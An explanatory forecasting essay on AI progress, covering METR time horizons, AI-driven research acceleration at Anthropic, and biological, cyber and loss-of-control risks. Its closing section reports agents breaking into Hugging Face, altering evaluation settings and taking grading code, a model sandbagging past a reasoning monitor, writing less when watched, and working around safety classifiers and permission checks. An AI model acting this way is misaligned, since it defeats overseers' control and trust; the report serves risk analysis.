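Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. It estimated the times for the rest, which is why the intervals for the latest models are so wide.

Even short tasks are hard to time. In a check on another benchmark, METR gave people four jobs that annotators had expected to take less than 15 minutes. The jobs took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had imagined an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, which METR's workers had not done.

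METR replies that such errors mostly affect all models in the same direction, so it trusts the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon. This is reasonable for tasks that many models sometimes complete, but less so for the longest tasks. If METR's estimates for those tasks are too high, they inflate only the newest models' horizons, since older models fail those tasks anyway, and the trend line becomes too steep.

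The choice of statistical model also adds uncertainty. In March, METR (2026) tried several reasonable alternatives and found that most lowered the recent 50% horizons, while often raising the 80% ones. Models may therefore be more consistent than the headline figures suggest, but on somewhat shorter tasks.

When human timings are scarce, researchers can estimate a task's length from how models perform on it. *BRIDGE* (2026) does this by building a scale of difficulty from the models' results and matching it to known human times. This costs much less than timing people on every task, but it still requires human times for some of them. If nobody has timed people on month-long tasks, forecasters have to extrapolate the scale beyond the data to estimate the lengths they most need to know.

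### Whether an hour always means the same thing

In October 2026, two statisticians at Berkeley reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the logarithm in METR's formula with a flexible curve f:

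log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

Here p is the probability of success, α is the model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The data determine the shape of f, which may rise steeply in some places and hardly at all in others.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A half-hour task was barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's version also predicted success better on tasks not used to fit it, on all twelve measures they tried.

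For a forecast of 2029, the change to past results is small. It mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era and barely changes the estimates for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' ability α without converting it to hours, the rescaled points lay almost exactly on METR's.

The effect on future results could be larger. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason to assume the relationship stays straight for tasks longer than those in the present set. If a month-long job is mostly a series of day-long jobs, the curve could flatten again, and a small gain in ability might take AI's horizon from a few days to several months. If long projects require skills that short ones don't, such as noticing that the whole plan is wrong, the curve could become much steeper and the horizon could stall. The dates extrapolated above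 assume that neither happens.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) goes further, arguing that no scale of AI capability can support claims like "AI is improving exponentially". Such a claim requires a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature, and nobody has one. The flat stretch illustrates this well. But forecasters can still ask when AI will be able to do a month-long project without such a unit, as long as they can recognise when it happens and accept that progress until then may not follow a straight line.

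### Curves that bend upward

Some forecasters think an exponential trend is too slow. In the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, one of the main possibilities was a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, the total time for all the doublings that follow is

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d

Infinitely many doublings would take only 10d months in total, at which point the horizon would be infinite. This would happen in July 2029 if the first doubling starts in March 2026 and takes four months, or in January 2032 if it takes seven. AI would reach work-year tasks in late 2027 or spring 2029, respectively, about seven to twelve months earlier than with a constant doubling time.

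In June 2025 a critic who writes under the name titotal published a long attack on this model. The main objection was that the starting horizon doesn't appear in the model's formula for when the horizon becomes infinite. An AI that could only do one-second tasks today would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that could do 16-hour tasks, if the first doubling took equally long for both. The model therefore predicted an early date almost regardless of how capable AI was, and titotal thought the forecasters had given far too little justification for the shape of the curve. The forecasters accepted some of the technical corrections but defended the curve's upward bend. They argued that an AI that can do everything people can do has no limit on the length of its tasks, so the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential.

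METR accepts that part of the argument. An AI that could do every task that human experts can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon by definition. The curve therefore has to bend upward before such an AI arrives, but this doesn't show that the bend has begun, or that each doubling will be 10% shorter than the last rather than 1%.

The data don't settle whether the trend will hold. METR found in 2025 that an exponential curve fitted much better than one that reaches infinity by a finite date, but it had data on only a dozen leading models and did not try more complicated curves, to avoid overfitting. The statistician Jonas Moss, whose work Nguyen and Fithian cite, concluded in February 2026 that the data couldn't distinguish between the possible trajectories.

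The shorter doubling times since 2023 and 2024 fit equally well with growth that keeps accelerating and with a single step up to a faster exponential when companies began to train reasoning models. If growth keeps accelerating, the doubling time should continue to shrink, whereas after a single step it should stay about the same.

So far, the evidence slightly favors the step. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and another forum member pointed out that the upward-bending curve in *AI 2027* required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. No model came close to that. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of only about five hours, and its 80% horizon would have been several times shorter. Over the past year, horizons have also doubled about every four months, which is no faster than METR's estimate for the period since 2024.

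The trend could still steepen if AI does more of the research that improves AI. METR thought in 2025 that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research and development once horizons reached tens of hours, and that this would shorten the time to month-long tasks. Horizons have now reached that level, at least on tasks that a computer can score, so METR's prediction can be checked against the actual pace of research inside AI companies.

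## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Asking researchers how much faster they work with AI is unreliable, because people are bad at judging this. METR showed the problem in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%.

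By early 2026 the slowdown had probably become a speedup. In newer data from METR (2026), programmers from the 2025 trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. The true gains were probably larger, because many programmers kept tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI. So the 2025 trial is out of date as evidence about the tools, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

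Even accurate reports of how much AI speeds up people's work can mislead, because AI also changes which tasks they choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, when the dashboard hardly matters to the project. For this reason, METR (2026) asked technical workers in a May 2026 survey how much more value they created with AI.

Counting output has a similar problem. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI. The company's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. One of METR's *Notes* argues that the figure still implies, on standard economic assumptions, that individual researchers work more than twice as fast. Another METR note found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written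 code changes that pass the automated tests in a popular benchmark.

A different approach is to ignore how people feel and measure how fast the models themselves improve.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also gave METR scores for models it had never released, though METR did not try those models itself.

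Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025:

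| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed produces the wider range, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. At the bottom of that range, there is hardly any speedup.

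METR has two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep and be a reason to prefer the lower figure. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case adding the rivals' models distorts the comparison, and that would be a reason to prefer the higher figure.

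The unreleased models matter a good deal here. With only the public ones, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then carried on at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that this story no longer fits once the internal models are on the chart. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

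METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but with AI they now try far more of their ideas. Other factors probably did a lot to start the speedup in late 2025, and another researcher named hiring as probably the largest of these. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

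The 80% figure is a judgement, and Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". So the speedup came mainly from people working with AI, and the fully automated research that short-timeline forecasts depend on had not begun.

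Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason, which is plausible, was that the information could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

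There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming what it already believed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

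Anthropic's numbers were close to METR's. Brinsa recounts that in August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Its private central estimate was just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

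### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

To double progress, researchers must work much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses three steps to work out how much faster. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The first step separates algorithms from chips. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add up:

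growth of effective compute = growth of training compute + growth from algorithms

Suppose training compute and algorithms each contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms contributed twice as much as compute to begin with, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

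The second step asks how much faster people must work to improve algorithms at that rate. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. Cotra combines the two with a Cobb–Douglas function, a formula that economists have long used to relate a factory's output to its workers and machines. Applied to research, it is

speed of algorithmic progress = k × L^a × E^(1−a)

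L is research labour, E is computing power for experiments, and k is a constant. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters compared with experiments. Cotra treats labour and experiments as about equally important, so a is one half and progress depends on the square root of labour. If E stays on its old trend, doubling the speed of progress requires four times the labour and tripling it requires nine times. Cotra's estimate of a 4- to 9-fold labour uplift comes from these figures.

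The choice of a makes a big difference:

| Importance of labour (a) | Uplift if algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

The third step allows for diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and each later one takes more work. Companies used to make up for this by hiring people and buying chips at a steady rate. When algorithms improve faster than this allowed, the easy ideas also run out faster, and AI has to do the extra work.

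If research effort (labour and experiments combined) normally has to grow by half every year to keep algorithms improving at a constant rate, a company that has gone at double speed for six months is six months ahead of schedule and needs about 1.22 times the effort that the doubling already required. If experiments stay on trend, labour has to rise by the square of 1.22, or about 1.5 times, so an uplift of four must become six. Cotra's estimate after this step is about ten, though substantially more or less is also plausible.

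Tenfold uplift means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, including the thinking, reading and meetings. This differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people never get ten times as much done as one. Greenblatt had proposed the same measure in April in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, calling it "serial labor acceleration". At the time he thought even a fourfold speedup at Anthropic very unlikely.

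Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji reactions to estimate how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and the average in October was about 12 times. This match is weak support for the tenfold estimate, given the 2025 trial.

The arithmetic also magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If chips and algorithms contributed equally, labour matters as much as experiments, and AI explains the whole speedup, the second step alone turns overall progress at 1.3 times the old rate into an uplift of 2.6. The uplift is 3.2 at 1.4 times the old rate, 9 at twice the rate and 25 at three times. METR's plausible range is therefore consistent with AI being anything from a useful assistant to something that would transform research.

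### Whether the speedup will feed on itself

If progress simply continues at twice the old rate, someone who thought six years of work remained should now expect it to take three. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion also depend on progress continuing to accelerate through a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers about this loop in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The paper describes the loop as the source of the belief, common in the field, that AI will matter more than any earlier technological revolution.

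Diminishing returns work against the loop. To see which effect wins, one can add them to the Cobb–Douglas formula:

speed of algorithmic progress = k × √(L × E) / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms discovered so far, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research and computing power is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L doubles. That multiplies the speed by √2, or about 1.41, while the increased difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β.

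The outcome then depends on β. If it is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the one before, and progress stays exponential. If it is 0.3, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and progress explodes. If it is 0.7, each takes 15% longer, and the explosion fades. These values are invented, and this version leaves out the possibility that AI researchers get cleverer as well as more numerous, which would make an explosion more likely.

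The formula also favours the loop by assuming that enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. A thousand brilliant researchers with no chips for experiments might achieve very little. If labour can't replace experiments so freely, research would speed up only until it was limited by the number of experiments the company could run. Erdil's doubts about a software-only singularity, described earlier, are partly about whether gains can continue for long on fixed resources.

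*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how hard METR looked or what it ruled out. A single year of faster progress is also weak evidence about β, because the speedup so far includes the one-time benefit of giving researchers good coding tools.

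### Turning the speedup into dates

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used METR's figures to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that could replace a company's human researchers. They first removed the part of the speedup that AI did not cause, attributing 80% of the doubling in pace to AI. This puts AI's contribution at 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times the historical pace, which they estimated is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

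They then tried several simple methods and one complicated one:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the extra uplift that comes with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
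| Tom Davidson's toy model, if a software-only singularity happens | some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | median of February 2027 |

The straight-line method assumes that research taste keeps improving at the recent rate, with no further help from automation. Its date depends on how one treats uncertainty in the model's settings. The index method gives December if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago.

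The filtered model starts from the group's existing computer model of AI progress, which simulates many possible futures with different settings. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was three months away. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than is usual in the model at this stage.

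Less than three months earlier, the same model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive in the group.

This weakens the case for the February date. The filter keeps only the most extreme few per cent of the model's futures, and there is little reason to trust a model's predictions about what follows an outcome to which it assigned such a low probability. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reasons the model had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion. In their published forecasts, which are more cautious than the filtered model, they say only that the milestone will probably come during 2027.

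The low probability could also mean that METR's estimate is too high. Suppose the higher figure had a 4% chance before METR's evidence, and the only alternative was a speedup of about 1.3 times, with a 96% chance. The evidence would have to be 24 times as likely under the higher figure to make the two equally probable. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3, so its evidence can't favor the higher figure nearly that strongly. Someone who trusted the old model would therefore conclude that the true speedup was probably smaller than METR estimated. The forecasters chose to trust METR more, which is defensible given that Anthropic's private estimate was also close to two.

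The six methods are not six independent confirmations, because they rely heavily on one company's data and at least two use the staff's own reports of their speed. A simpler model in METR's *Notes* from February 2026, with only eight parameters, had predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Most of the difference between that date and the new ones comes from nine months of evidence about Anthropic.

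### Other explanations for the speedup

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, then changed position two weeks later. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that AI explains much less of the speedup than METR thinks, and that the speedup is weak evidence of superintelligence in any case.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. Cotra assumes in the arithmetic that experiment compute stayed on trend. Tadepalli thinks it almost certainly didn't, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips. Under Greenblatt's model, if experiment compute were at twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no change in how much AI helps.

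In August, OpenAI researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The Rundown AI notes that they also had more computing power, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from AI agents.

This is a good objection, though it leaves most of a doubling unexplained. In Cotra's formula, doubling experiment compute halves the required labour uplift, from 4–9 to 2–4.5 before diminishing returns, which is still large. And if Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI had made its researchers so productive, AI was partly responsible for that gain too. The objection matters more for future progress, because a company can move only so many chips from other uses to experiments, so any part of the speedup that came from moving them will not keep compounding.

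Tadepalli also thinks the labour uplift is too large to believe. The earlier explainer had used a sevenfold speedup, well below the 12 in the Slack polls. Tadepalli later calculated that a company with a sevenfold uplift would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its best AI models. The 98% figure assumes that a team's speed grows only with the square root of its size. A sevenfold speedup is then equivalent to having 49 times as many people, so the company could keep its models and one researcher in 49 and work as fast as the full team would without the models. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject that trade.

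OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The headcount answer implies an uplift of about 1.3 times, the square root of 1/0.6, since 60% of the team would remain. The computing power answer implies about the same. In Greenblatt's model, that uplift makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher than 1.3.

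The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. People who answer "12 times" might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive, although the two mean the same thing. They may also be thinking of the jobs where AI helped most. Tadepalli wrote the review of METR's assessment in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a working week without AI. That is a fivefold speedup, but only on one job that was unusually well suited to AI.

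METR would agree about the polls, which it treated as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) made similar criticisms of the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, finding that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. But METR's estimate that progress has doubled comes mainly from benchmarks and internal data. Showing that the polls are inflated therefore removes one piece of support for Cotra's tenfold uplift but does not change METR's estimate.

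OpenAI's survey deserves some of the same suspicion, because its respondents were also guessing about a situation they have never been in, and they work at a different company. The question compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, a strong model from December 2025, so the 1.3 figure excludes any speedup from GPT-5.2 itself. That is still roughly the right comparison for judging METR's finding, because METR also measured a change since late 2025.

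Tadepalli's figures for experiment compute at twice its trend (1.24) and the uplift from OpenAI's survey (about 1.11) multiply to nearly 1.4. That is well below two, but it matches METR's result when METR included models from every developer. More chips and modest help from AI could therefore account for all of a 1.4-times acceleration, while a twofold acceleration would mean something much larger is happening at Anthropic. Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing the growth of its experiment compute or by asking its researchers the question from OpenAI's survey.

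Google DeepMind's recovery is further evidence for the smaller figure. Tadepalli had assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic would stay ahead because they had better internal models for research. Then DeepMind's Gemini 4 models caught up on many public benchmarks, even though its reported results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI made Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast, it would be odd for a rival without that advantage to close the gap. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models. That weakens the point, because METR's case for a lasting speedup depends on those models.

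Tadepalli's remaining objection is that evidence that AI is automating AI research is not evidence that the automated researchers will quickly produce an AI better than experts in every other field. This objection would stand even if METR were right about everything. People with long timelines, such as Erdil, mostly dispute this later step, because they expect the need for data from outside AI research to delay it. Lifland and colleagues treat it as another research problem, which better researchers will solve sooner. METR did not study this step, so its assessment favours neither view.

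## Whether capable AI means destructive AI

Even an AI better than experts in every field would cause a catastrophe only if it did something terrible or helped someone else do it. Arguments about timelines often cover this step only briefly. Being able to cause a catastrophe doesn't always lead to one. For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could have destroyed each other's cities, but neither did.

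AI companies mostly measure what their models can do. They compare each new model with thresholds, which are levels of dangerous skill that call for stricter safeguards. The table shows where two leading models stood in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

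| Threshold | What the model can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help with known severe threats | Astra treated as reaching it |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work without people | Not reached |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Break into many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal | Reached |
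| Anthropic, CB-1 | Meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon | Reached |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |

### Biological weapons

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, laboratory skill, materials and the intent to kill many people. AI mainly helps with the knowledge. OpenAI suspects that novices struggle most with laboratory work, especially fixing failed experiments and learning the tricks that practitioners rarely write down.

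In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee about six months of research with biosecurity experts (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). Some steps towards a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The AI models of the time could supply some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without suitable safeguards, AI would be able to supply all of it within two to three years (between July 2025 and July 2026). He gave no date for AI escaping human control, which he considered a long-term risk.

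Both companies tightened their safeguards near the start of that period. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called ASL-3, though it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold for them, as gentic.news notes. In July OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, also as a precaution.

Models have since become much better at written tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 56% on 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, on which 36 virologists had averaged 22%. It passed OpenAI's indicative threshold on three of the four tests for the High level, though it passed one of those only because OpenAI counts a refusal as a success. On the fourth, which involves correcting errors in published laboratory procedures, it scored 41%, below the 54% threshold that OpenAI set at the level of a strong expert.

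These scores are weak evidence of what a beginner could do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 beginners. Those who could use AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as those who had only the internet. The margin of error ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI may have made no difference. But the models in the trial are now more than a year old.

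Amodei was therefore roughly right about when companies would have to take the danger seriously, but nobody has shown that AI can fill in *all* the missing steps. The absence of a large biological attack since then hardly counts against him, because he was warning about a world without safeguards. But "substantial risk" is too vague to score, and some of the evidence in his favour is his own company's judgement.

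The companies are now unsure about the next level up, where AI would help experts make something new. OpenAI ran four tests of biological prediction for this level, and Astra missed the threshold on all of them. On one test, it did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, its November model, by giving experts 16 hours to use it on stand-ins for weapons research, including one involving viruses that infect only bacteria. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for an earlier model was 8.4 days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but complains that nobody knows what score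 would have counted as crossing it. He also doubts that this method will give warning before a later model crosses it.

Gentic.news similarly objects that when evidence is hard to get, companies will tend to conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold. This is a fair worry about CB-2. At the lower level, though, both companies acted in 2025 before they were sure a model had crossed it.

### What experts think the risk is

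For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates on the assumption that AI had reached various levels of skill by early 2026. The median expert's answers were:

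| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the best virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts underestimated AI's progress by at least five years on a test in their own field.

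At face value, the experts' answers now imply a risk of about 1.5% a year, or 4% over three years, but there are two reasons to think this is too high. First, AI passed the test without clearly helping beginners in the laboratory, and experts who misjudged how hard the test was for AI may also have misjudged what passing it would mean. Second, the 1.5% assumes none of the stronger safeguards. In the flu scenario, those safeguards remove about 90% of the extra risk.

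Some of those safeguards exist. Anthropic uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to check requests to Claude Fable for dangerous biology. It says that when a classifier flags a request, a model with weaker biology skills answers instead. The company accepted that this would block legitimate researchers too. But the 0.4% figure also depends on the strongest models being closed, so that nobody can download one and remove its protections, and on laws that make DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders.

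Screening may become less reliable. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a version of Astra that does not refuse requests. The model's answer was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks on a test of evading such screening, although the reviewers were unsure whether the answer would work in practice.

Even the highest of these estimates is for an epidemic much smaller than Covid-19. An expert could accept it and still think AI is very unlikely to help anyone end civilisation by 2029.

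### Cyberattacks

Test results are a better guide to real danger in cybersecurity than in biology, because an AI can carry out a cyberattack itself. It doesn't need a laboratory or an inexperienced person to follow its instructions, and a failed attempt is only a small setback.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber skills in its next model. All its earlier models had been at the High level or below. A month later, its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach Critical.

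Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, but OpenAI suspects that memory helped. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from training. So OpenAI built a second test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers.

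Chrome is among the most heavily attacked and best defended programs in the world, so this is strong evidence of ability. It also shows that dangerous skills can arrive before AI is good at improving AI. OpenAI puts Astra at its highest level for cyberattacks but below even the High threshold for improving AI itself. A forecaster who waits for automated AI research before worrying about destructive capability could be years late in recognizing the danger from cyberattacks.

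But causing a catastrophe takes much more than finding a flaw in a browser. An attacker would have to get around the safeguards on a model like Astra, or get hold of a model without them. The attack would then have to disable systems that keep people alive, in many places at once, and keep them down longer than operators can cope using repairs and backups. Few people want to cause that much harm. Criminals usually want money, which gives them a reason to leave their victims able to pay, and governments have reason to fear retaliation.

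OpenAI released Astra widely on 3 September, with extra monitoring and some of its cyber skills reserved for trusted users. No cyber catastrophe had followed by early December. Three months is too short to show that the safeguards work, but the release does show that a model can reach the top level of a company's danger scale without immediate disaster.

### AI systems acting against human control

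Loss of control could happen without anyone wanting a catastrophe, but it requires an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, hides what it is doing and keeps running when people try to stop it.

The most striking evidence so far is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated. METR later investigated and found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unapproved message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI says that on 19 July, five agents built on the work of others to run commands on its research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code.

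So AI agents can organise themselves in large numbers, break into a real company and interfere with their developer's own systems. Christiano's takeover forecast depends on these abilities, among others. The agents' main motive seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored, which is a much smaller aim than power over people. It still led them to seek access that nobody had given them, which fits the 2022 LessWrong post's argument that very different goals can call for the same dangerous steps.

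The incident doesn't show whether agents could keep what they had taken once people tried to remove them. A takeover would require them to do so for months or years against companies and governments that knew what was happening.

OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and monitors that alert staff, who can stop the work. It also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by GPT-5.6 Sol.

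But Astra is also much better at hiding its skills. OpenAI told both models to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably tell if Astra secretly underperformed. This weakens every threshold in the table above, because a model that can hide its skills could cross one without anyone knowing.

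Other tests were more reassuring. In one, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. When Astra learned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote less of it down, though nobody had asked it to evade the monitor. But a second monitor, which could also see its actions, caught every successful attack. Astra also failed to hide long mathematical reasoning inside an ordinary programming task, so it probably can't yet work out a complicated plot without leaving traces.

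That limit may not last. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, without writing down any reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that the 31-minute figure could be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It also found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, always seemingly to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. Even a rate this low matters at scale, since 0.01% of ten million outputs is a thousand.

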